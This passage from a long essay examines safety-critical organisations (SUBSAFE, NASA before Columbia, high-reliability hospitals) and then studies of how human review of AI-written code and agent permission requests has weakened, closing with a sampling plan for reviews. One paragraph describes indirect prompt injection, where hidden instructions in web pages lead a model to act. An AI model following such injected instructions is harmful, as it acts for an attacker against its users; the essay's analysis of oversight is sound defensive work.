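SUBSAFE itself began to slip after about 20 years. NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole programme in 1984 and set up the independent safety and quality office the following year. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several incidents raised doubts about the quality of SUBSAFE work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior experts to investigate, and the Challenger disaster in January 1986 added urgency. The reviews found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". They also found that people were beginning to treat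 standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

No certified submarine had sunk in that time, so the Navy could not have discovered the slippage by counting losses. It discovered the slippage through audits and by examining the programme itself in response to their findings.

The Navy also tries to keep people alert. Every year NAVSEA staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Designers and senior managers often go on sea trials, so their own safety depends on whether the boat is watertight. There is no separate evidence on how much these measures help. Research on vigilance suggests that the effect of a yearly reminder would fade without the audits, but the reminder might make people more willing to put up with being audited.

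The records are only as reliable as the people who create them. In 2021 a former director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud over steel castings for Navy submarine hulls. According to the US Department of Justice, she falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches between 1985 and 2017, about half of the steel the foundry made for the Navy. The company found out when a colleague preparing to replace her noticed suspicious results. Reviewers who checked only that the paperwork was complete would have found nothing wrong. If half the batches had false results, a backcheck of ten random batches would almost certainly have included at least one of them.

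### What SUBSAFE's record can prove

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the 40 years between the start of SUBSAFE and Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Scorpion was not certified because it was built before Thresher sank and had not received the design changes, as The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) explains.

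Luck is very unlikely to explain the improvement. If losses had continued at the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 13 submarines in those 40 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been less than one in 10,000. But this doesn't prove that SUBSAFE was responsible, because submarines, training and navigation all changed a great deal between 1915 and 2003.

The old rate also includes many losses that SUBSAFE could not have prevented. Most of the 16 happened before or during the Second World War. Of the three submarines lost at sea between the end of the war and 1963, Cochino sank after a fire and Stickleback after a collision. Only Thresher's loss was the kind SUBSAFE is designed to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, the Navy would have expected about two more in the next 40 years, with an 11 per cent chance of none. The record is encouraging by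 this narrower test, but it could still be due to chance.

The near-sinking of USS San Francisco in 2005 provides some further evidence. The submarine hit an undersea mountain and was severely damaged, but got home. Two officials told The Day that SUBSAFE had been critical to its return. They may well be right, since the programme's purpose is to help a damaged submarine stay afloat, but nobody knows how an uncertified submarine would have fared in the same collision.

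One of the officials, Duryea, also worried that people would grow complacent, ignorant or arrogant after so many years without a loss. SUBSAFE's audits have found and corrected faults in its own work, which is better evidence for the programme than its accident record. An organisation judging a similar programme should therefore ask how many faults the audits found last year and what happened to them.

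### NASA before Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which it had photographs, although the design requirements did not allow it. NASA had come to accept the foam strikes much as it had accepted damage to Challenger's O-rings.

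NASA and the Navy started comparing their safety practices in August 2002. Sullivan told Congress that 40 NAVSEA staff visited the Kennedy Space Center from 13 to 17 January 2003, the week of Columbia's launch there on the 16th, and that NASA briefed them on how it made sure shuttles were safe to fly.

NASA and NAVSEA arranged authority differently. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule, but also controlled the technical requirements and any waivers. The investigation board counted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third had gone ten years without review, so NASA could not know whether they still made sense. NAVSEA's technical authority also grants exceptions, but treats them as unusual and must identify the risk each time.

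The burden of proof was different too. After the launch, some engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras or satellites to see how bad the damage was. Managers did not pursue the requests, and the board concluded that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They could not do that without the pictures. Under SUBSAFE's rule, missing evidence would have counted against the people who thought the shuttle was fine.

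The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. It would control technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Such an authority would have removed one source of pressure. Before Columbia's flight, NASA had given shuttle staff a screensaver counting down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, so staff could see that managers cared about the deadline, whatever they said about safety. But independent engineers can still share a mistaken belief, as Thiokol's did about the O-rings, so the authority would still need outside challenge and regular reviews of old decisions.

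### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could make some technologies safe. He developed his *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully predict, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble spreads too quickly for people to understand and stop it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

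Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected this history to favour the HRO researchers, but found a long series of dangerous incidents. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to monitor an American early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a technical fault from a Soviet attack. If one of the bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

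Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that because no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, Sagan's incidents could show either how close the country came to disaster or how well its defences worked. Which interpretation is right depends on how many independent safeguards were left each time. If only one switch remained between a crashed bomb and an explosion, the outcome was lucky. An organisation can assess its own near misses in the same way, by checking how many safeguards were left.

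Leveson and colleagues think Perrow's theory makes poor predictions. Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but both have had low accident rates. He rated mining and manufacturing much lower on both measures, but mining has always been dangerous, and oil refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged some systems' complexity by how often they failed, which would make the argument circular.

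They also argue that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. These organisations had avoided much of the tight coupling that Perrow rightly considered dangerous, so the HRO researchers' favourite examples do not refute him.

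### Whether the practices transfer

Leveson and colleagues also criticise HRO researchers for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement produced a signal that its software treated as a landing. The software then shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

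Reviewers could have approved every part of the lander as meeting its specification. A designated challenger, or a team of engineers who analyse the whole system, also has to check whether the specifications are safe in combination.

The power to stop work doesn't transfer automatically either. A junior sailor can safely call off a landing because the aircraft can usually go round again in an empty sky. Leveson and colleagues note that at busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Stopping was also unsafe when the prescribing block delayed patients' treatment. Before an organisation lets everyone stop the work, it should make sure that stopping is safe, or give people enough information to tell when it isn't.

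The organisations the Berkeley group studied also had advantages that most lack. They understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Safety rarely conflicted with their main purpose. A peacetime carrier, for example, loses little by cancelling a training flight in bad weather. SUBSAFE has similar advantages. Flooding is disastrous for any mission, so the Navy seldom has a reason to accept more risk of it, and it has no competitors that could put it out of business. Chemical companies and software firms, by contrast, often have to trade safety against other goals.

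Rochlin's account of the carriers qualifies this objection. Their equipment was stable, but their crews changed constantly, so at least some of the practices work despite staff turnover. These practices may suit a hospital with many new nurses better than a company that replaces its technology every year.

### Choosing cases by their success

The most serious weakness of the original research is that the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records. If 100 organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of a disaster every year, about 67 of them will get through 20 years without one, purely by luck. A researcher who studies only those 67 will find many shared practices, but the other 33 may have had them too.

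The Berkeley researchers replied that they had never claimed, as Perrow and Sagan said they had, that these practices guaranteed safety. They had wanted to describe how the organisations managed such demanding work from day to day. This is a fair defence of the original studies, but a weaker one of the training programmes and consultants that now offer the five principles as a way to prevent accidents.

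Leveson and colleagues prefer to start with the hazard, by working out what must never happen in a particular system, who or what prevents it, and how those controls might weaken over time. Where possible, an organisation should remove the hazard or fit an interlock before adding more people to check, which agrees with the action hierarchy that hospitals use. In their simulation of NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because mistakes led to more rework, and made the design much less safe. This was a model, not an observed project, but it suggests that managers may sometimes give up safety to save very little time.

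### Tests of adoption in hospitals

Hospitals have tried hardest to copy high-reliability organisations, so they offer the most evidence on whether the principles help elsewhere. In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, was about to adopt the principles and asked its VA Evidence Synthesis Program to review the research. The reviewers found 20 relevant articles, seven of which evaluated results. The later journal version covered 23 articles, including nine that evaluated results.

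In the four most comprehensive programmes, serious safety events fell by 55 to 100 per cent, and hospitals that had run their programmes longer had improved more. But the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Only one study supported each programme, and none compared the hospital with others over the same period. Most of the studies came from children's hospitals.

Such large falls have other possible explanations. A hospital is most likely to start a safety programme after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better anyway. Serious events are also rare in any one hospital. A hospital that averages three a year will have none in about one year in 20, which would look like a fall of 100 per cent.

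The programmes typically combined staff training, better investigation of accidents, coaching by colleagues and short daily safety meetings, so the studies can't show which part helped. The programmes can also be expensive. Between 2007 and 2012, Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio increased its quality improvement staff from 8 to 33 and its quality improvement budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. Some of the improvement may have come simply from having 25 more people working on safety.

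The VA tested its own programme at the Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri from 2016 to 2018 and compared it with all VA hospitals, which is a stronger design. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) reports that Truman's safety culture scores, death rate and complication rate improved relative to the others, but its rate of serious safety events did not. The death rate also began to improve immediately, which is surprising for a programme that depended on years of training and suggests that something else may have contributed. The researchers could not rule this out because only one hospital was in the programme.

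The VA then extended the programme to its whole network. Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024) evaluated it with data from 139 facilities between 2019 and 2023. According to PSNet, safety culture scores improved and staff reported more events in the two years after it began. More reports can mean that staff are more open or that more is going wrong. At Truman, reports of low-harm events rose while the serious event rate stayed level with other hospitals' rates, which fits greater openness. But neither survey scores nor reports show that fewer patients came to harm.

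Vogus, Lee and Mossburg (2025), in *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety*, are more optimistic. They cite a study of nursing units in which each extra point on a seven-point scale of high-reliability practice was associated with 25 per cent fewer medication errors and 37 per cent fewer falls. Vogus co-wrote that study. Comparing units avoids studying only successes, but a well-staffed unit might have both better practices and fewer falls.

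In a study of a network of children's hospitals, a culture of safety was associated with lower levels of serious harm, but leadership and formal improvement methods were not. In an earlier survey of 46 hospitals in the same network, 80 per cent had rated themselves as "approaching high reliability", so the ratings may not have distinguished well between hospitals. Interviews at a Canadian children's hospital showed that managers had aimed its high-reliability programme mostly at nurses, and that people had used deference to expertise less than most of the other principles. Deferring to expertise requires senior people to give up some authority, so it may be the easiest principle to leave out.

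The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published another review of HRO programmes in 2025, by Fricke, Galligan and colleagues. It is a rapid review, which takes shortcuts to finish sooner. According to the New York State Dental Association (2025), the agency warns that these shortcuts may make the findings less certain, especially on subjects with a large literature.

### A test on aircraft accidents

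American air traffic control was one of the organisations that inspired the high-reliability principles hospitals later adopted. O'Neil and Kriz (2013), in *Do High-Reliability Systems Have Lower Error Rates?*, took an earlier study of how air traffic control developed these characteristics over time and compared the changes with the rate of commercial aircraft accidents. Accidents fell as the characteristics became more established, and the effect was small but statistically significant.

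This design is better than looking only at an organisation that already has a good record, because it includes the years before the practices were in place. Its weakness is that flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. For example, aircraft gained devices that warn pilots of nearby planes and of the ground. A statistical model can separate the effect of these devices from that of organisational changes only if the two happened at different times. Many accidents also have causes that air traffic controllers can't influence, such as engine failure, so even a large improvement in controllers' work might reduce the total number of accidents only slightly.

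## What happens to human review when AI tools do the work

In many software teams, AI tools now write most of the code and people mainly check it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Some of these tools are *coding agents*, which take on a task, write the code and submit it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that the team can review before merging it into its software. In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026). Most (82 per cent) said they spent less time writing code, and their work was shifting towards directing the tools and checking the results.

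These teams depend on review more than they used to, but people are bad at continually looking for occasional faults in work that a machine usually gets right. Automation bias makes this harder. Researchers can study the effects closely because review systems record every approval and comment.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become less critical of code written by AI agents as they get used to it. From public records on the code-hosting site GitHub, they selected 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. These people did 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025, each ending in an approval, a request for changes or comments without a verdict.

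Approvals rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between an agent submitting its code and someone reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't mean that people were reading more carefully.

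When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. This comparison is safer than the one between the first and last tenths, which makes the change look larger. The researchers appear to have formed the tenths by pooling all the reviews and sorting them by their place in each reviewer's sequence. The typical reviewer did only 17 reviews, so the last tenth would come mostly from a few people who did many, and they may have been more approving from the start.

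To test whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code in 30.7 per cent of reviews and human-written code in 37.8 per cent. General leniency would have raised both rates, but by June approvals of human-written code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below the rate for agents' code.

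This comparison doesn't rule out that the agents' code got better. If agents improved while human programmers stayed the same, approval rates would diverge in just this way, and all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Programmers may also have given their easier tasks to agents and kept the harder ones, which attract more objections. The approval rate is also counted per review, so it rises when agents need fewer reviews per change. If an agent needs three reviews to get a change approved, one review in three is an approval. If it later needs only two, the rate rises to one in two, even if reviewers are just as careful as before.

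Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They point out that the typical pull request did not get smaller, so the work had not obviously become easier to review. They also found that a reviewer's approvals tracked the number of agent reviews that person had done more closely than the date, whereas improvements in the agents should have affected everyone as the months passed. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, and people may also learn to give an agent clearer instructions.

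Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen close to 14 per cent, the usual rate for human-written code. Both findings could be right, because a team can start reviewing every change while spending less time on each, and because the two studies cover periods that barely overlap.

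Agarwal and colleagues warn that results like these depend on definitions. In 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets less independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

### A company that set out to double its output

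In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

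The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The rest of the human reviews were approvals with no comment.

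These percentages hide how much the total amount of reviewing changed. Combining them with the growth in volume gives rough figures for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, and the number they approved without comment nearly tripled. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

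Some of this was deliberate. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which changed its stated standard for that work. When a reviewer approves code without reading it, the standard stays the same but practice falls further below it. The company's records don't show how many of the approvals without comments came from reviewers who hadn't read the code, since a careful reviewer may also have nothing to say.

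### What reverts and later fixes can miss

The researchers looked for signs that more bad code was getting through. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers also checked how often a developer followed a merged pull request with a bug fix in the same body of code within 7 or 14 days. Fixes were more common after pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written, but new features were too, by about the same amount, so the developers were doing more work overall rather than more repair in particular.

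These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people would otherwise have found. Human review may also never have prevented many reverts, which would fit the reanalysis of the Qt project, where measures of review did little to improve predictions of defects.

But both measures can miss serious harm. The test of later fixes doesn't count a repair by a colleague, a repair in another part of the company's software, or one that comes three weeks later. Neither measure captures undiscovered security holes, or code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change next year. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. And when a tool can write a fix in minutes, developers may repair a bad change instead of undoing it.

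Less reassuringly, the researchers also estimated that bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold among developers who adopted AI tools, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. The extra fixes may have dealt with old faults that nobody had had time to fix, or with new ones in AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they lacked the company's records of reported bugs. AI tools also title pull requests more consistently than people do, which makes their fixes easier to identify and count.

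### The same attention spread over more code

Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026. By then the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Review rates changed little. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

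By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on code in 2024, and 46 per cent as many on code with no detected AI use. Growing trust in AI does not easily explain the second fall, unless much of that code was AI-written too. This is possible, because the researchers could detect AI use only when it left a trace, and they found traces in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end.

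If a contributor submits 2.8 times as much code and gets 46 per cent as many comments per line, total comments still rise by about 30 per cent. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with a pooled average, but it fits the idea that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention to spread over much more code. AI tools may also use more lines for the same job, which would reduce comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful.

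The review rate held steady except for 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' pull requests in 2024, but the rate later dropped below 30 per cent. In projects that were active throughout, it was about 40 per cent.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. In the survey, 35 per cent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Compared with the period before AI-assisted coding, 47 per cent said this happened more often and 19 per cent said it happened less often.

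Large pull requests were the most common complaint. At least half the time, 47 per cent of respondents met pull requests they considered too large, and 41 per cent felt pressure to review faster. One interviewee said of colleagues who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read code less closely when a colleague had a good record, but could no longer do so because he didn't know how much of it the colleague had written themselves.

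Newman and colleagues tried four measures of how much developers used or encountered AI review, and found that none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the review workload. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not, probably because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to try it. Still, 78 per cent of respondents thought AI had made their reviews better, and 68 per cent thought it had made them faster. But 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI, and the study found no strategy that developers considered helpful against this.

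Only about 9 per cent of the people invited to take the survey responded, and comparisons with the past relied on memory. The survey is also better at detecting strain than unconscious carelessness, because reviewers who don't realise they have stopped looking closely would not report it. Fewer comments do not always mean less care. Seventy-one per cent of respondents said they now paid more attention to matters such as a change's design and purpose, which may lead them to comment less on individual lines.

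### Habituation, overload or justified trust

Reviewers may have become less careful because they rarely find anything wrong (*habituation*). They may have too much code to review in the time available (*overload*). Or the AI tools may have improved enough to make a quicker review reasonable (*justified trust*).

An invented example shows why the quality of the code matters so much. Suppose 10 in every 100 pull requests contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 70 per cent of them, so three get through. If the tools improve until only 5 in 100 are faulty, but reviewers trust them more and catch only 40 per cent, three still get through. The reviewers' trust has cancelled the benefit of the better tools. If reviewers relax by the same amount but the tools have not improved, six get through. Tripling the company's output would triple the number of faults in every case.

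Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also reduced their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had correctly learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. This argument is weak. Better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and people usually write less when they approve a change than when they object to it, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. Reviewers can also be right to spend less time on work that has become more reliable.

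There is better evidence of overload at the company that doubled its output. The median reviewer there kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. After allowing for size, author and month, AI-written pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments than others and were no less likely to get a human review. If reviewers had relaxed mainly because they trusted AI, they would probably have commented less on its code. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, also found descriptions of overload in developers' forums, including a team in which six reviewers faced 30 pull requests a day. They found the posts by searching for "AI slop", so they mostly heard from unhappy developers.

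One cause of shallow review can also lead to another. A reviewer who skims because of a backlog and sees no harm may keep skimming after the backlog clears. Agarwal and colleagues theorise, based on developers' writing, that shallow review also leaves people with a poorer understanding of the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. The same developers report that AI-written code looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful even when they aren't busy.

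Experiments could separate the explanations:

| Test | Habituation | Overload | Justified trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give randomly chosen reviewers fewer pull requests | Little change | Closer review | Little change |
| Label the same code as AI-written or human-written | Less care with the AI label | No difference | Less care with the AI label |
| Compare faults that got past early and late reviews | More in late reviews, unless the code has improved | More in busy weeks | No more in late reviews |

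The most useful study would have experts examine a random sample of pull requests as the agents first submitted them, some from early in a team's use of AI and some from later. The experts would count the serious faults and check how many the original reviewers caught. Seeding errors would measure how often reviewers catch mistakes but not how often agents make them, and justified trust depends on both. None of the code review studies described here measured either rate, so they show that scrutiny per change has fallen in several settings but not whether it has fallen too far.

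### Unchecked AI output in courts and consultancies

The evidence from other professions is mostly individual failures. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and cited nonexistent decisions in a court filing. A colleague admitted to practise in that court signed the filing without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and in June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

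In a California insurance case two years later, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who copied its citations into the brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two cited cases did not exist. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations, and the firms had to pay about $31,000. Consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist.

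The two court filings each went through a second lawyer who could have checked the citations, and each person involved seems to have relied on another. But these cases can't show that checking has declined, because nobody knows how many filings now contain AI output, or how often lawyers looked up every citation before AI tools existed. Such errors are also unusually likely to come out in court, where the other side has a reason to look up the cases. A consultant's client may have no reason to check a report's references, so unchecked AI output could be more common in consultancy than the few known examples suggest.

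### How often users approve an agent's requests

Many coding agents ask their user for permission before running a command or changing a file, which amounts to a required review of each step. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests. That figure is weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless we know how many requests a careful user would refuse. If only 2 per cent were dangerous or mistaken, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent.

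Another Anthropic analysis that year examined how people's use of the agent changes as they gain experience. New users let it run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The first difference alone would suggest habituation, but the two together may mean that some experienced users stopped approving each step so they could watch the work as a whole and step in when it went wrong. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

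### Whether this is normalization of deviance

In an essay quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the AI industry is repeating the process that Vaughan found at NASA. He says that language models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and the model may follow them. Companies still let models take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their guard or stop having people check, because "it worked last time". Rehberger writes that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

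The company that doubled its output fits part of Vaughan's description of normalization of deviance. It had reviewed nearly all its code, then came to accept that people would not review about a third of it, and saw no reason in its reverts to stop. But He and colleagues do not report that the company explained away any warning comparable to the O-ring damage, which NASA's engineers saw repeatedly and redefined as acceptable. The company had also introduced a different check, review by AI. If the AI reviewers catch as much as people did, the change was a sensible revision of the rule, but nobody outside the company has shown whether they do.

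How well Rehberger's claim holds depends on why scrutiny fell. Habituation fits it best, because a reviewer who relaxes after a run of harmless approvals is doing what he describes, though individually and without formal decisions like NASA's. Overload is closer to Rasmussen's account, in which pressure to produce more is enough to cause drift. Many developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed knew their reviews fell short and disliked it, so the lower standard had not become normal for them. If reviewers' trust in the tools is justified, checking less is not deviance.

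Agarwal and colleagues found that teams on GitHub at first merged much of the code written by AI agents without review, then began to review it about as often as human-written code. This trend is evidence against a steady decline in checking. Some organisations are also openly setting opposite rules. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while the Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, requires human review. StrongDM's practice may be riskier than Debian's, but it is an open decision that outsiders can judge, not a gradual erosion of review.

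The studies of code review can't settle Rehberger's main worry, which is deliberate attack. A long run without accidents is some evidence that ordinary mistakes are rare, as long as conditions stay the same. An attacker changes the conditions by looking for the input that makes the system fail, and may wait until the system controls something worth stealing. If a company's agents have read 10,000 web pages without incident, but none contained a hidden instruction, the company has learned nothing about how its agents would respond to one.

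## Setting up safeguards in a team that uses AI tools

A software team whose AI tools write more code than its members can read has to choose deliberately which changes people will check. Otherwise, reviewers skim whatever arrives on a busy day. In an invented example, a team has ten reviewers who each have six hours a week for reviewing, the low end of the six to ten hours that the typical developer spent in the survey by Newman and colleagues. The team gets 300 pull requests a week, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 150 hours a week, but the team has only 60.

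### Writing the standard and measuring practice

Suppose the team's current rule is that a colleague must review every pull request. Sixty hours of review time for 300 changes allows 12 minutes each, so reviewers can follow the rule only by skimming. The team needs a standard that fits into 60 hours and states which changes nobody will read. The standard should also treat a developer who assigns work to an AI agent as the author of the resulting changes, so that the developer's approval doesn't count as an independent review. Someone outside the team who would be accountable for a serious failure should approve the standard and set a date for reconsidering it.

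Before announcing any new safeguards, the manager should find out what reviewers do now. The review system's records for the past month show how many changes were reviewed by someone other than the author, how large those changes were, and how quickly they were approved. Two people can also re-review 40 randomly chosen changes, which takes 20 hours and only has to be done once. This gives a rough estimate of how many faults get through, which the team needs to tell later whether the new arrangement is better.

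### Sorting changes and assigning hours

The team then sorts changes by the harm a mistake could do. It treats a change as high-risk if it affects payments, logins, customers' personal data or the system that releases new software. A program can apply this rule by checking which files a change alters, so an author in a hurry can't get a high-risk change treated as low-risk by arguing for it. Sorting by whether AI wrote the code would work less well. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed found it hard to say how much of a pull request AI had written, and a wrong charge to a customer's card does the same harm whoever wrote the code.

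In this team, 60 of the 300 changes are high-risk. Reviewers examine all of those and a random fifth of the other 240:

| Use of the week's hours | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of high-risk changes | 60 | 30 |
| Reviews of randomly chosen low-risk changes | 48 | 24 |
| Seeded errors (half an hour each to write and to review) | 4 | 4 |
| Backchecks of finished reviews | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 60 |

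No person reads the remaining 192 changes, nearly two-thirds of the total. That may sound alarming, but the old rule only hid the shortage.

The plan uses every available hour, so the standard must also specify what to cut when people are absent. If two of the ten are on holiday, the team has 48 hours. It can keep the high-risk reviews and the tests of its reviewers and cut the sample from 48 changes to 24. If output doubled, the 120 high-risk changes would take all 60 hours, leaving none for the sample or the tests. The team would then have to find more reviewers or merge fewer high-risk changes, and it is better to agree on which before a backlog appears.

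Managers should count reviewing when they assess people's work. A developer assessed only on their own merged pull requests has a strong reason to rush through reviewing other people's. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon has revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

### What a sample can find

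Suppose the team's coding agent has picked up a bad habit. When it writes code that calls another service, it sometimes leaves out the time limit, so the program freezes if that service is down. The fault is in 5 per cent of the low-risk changes, or 12 of the 240, and reviewers catch it in 70 per cent of the changes they read. Each faulty change has a 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent, chance of being both sampled and caught. The chance that the team finds at least one is

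1 − 0.86¹² ≈ 84%.

But on average it finds fewer than two of the twelve, so about ten get through.

The sample is useful because it shows the team what kind of fault to look for. Once a reviewer has found one missing time limit, the team can search the rest of the code for others and write an automatic test that blocks any new change with the same fault. Correcting only the one the reviewer found would achieve little. Finding no faults in the sample also doesn't justify treating the 192 unread changes as approved. Even if reviewers find no case of this fault in four weeks, it could still be in about 2 per cent of low-risk changes, or five a week.

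Sampling works less well if the twelve faults have nothing in common, because finding one does not help to find the others. It isn't clear how often AI tools repeat the same mistakes. Several developers with heavy review loads complained to Newman and colleagues in interviews that they kept seeing the same ones. In the larger survey, though, 32 per cent said this happened less often than before AI-assisted coding, and 24 per cent said more often.

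Rarer faults take longer to find. If the missing time limit affected only 1 per cent of low-risk changes, the team would have a 30 per cent chance of finding a case in one week and about a 76 per cent chance in four. Halving the sample during a holiday week reduces the chance of finding the more common fault from 84 to 58 per cent. A program should pick the sample after authors have submitted their work, so that neither authors nor reviewers can steer it towards easy changes.

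### Testing the reviewers and inviting an outsider

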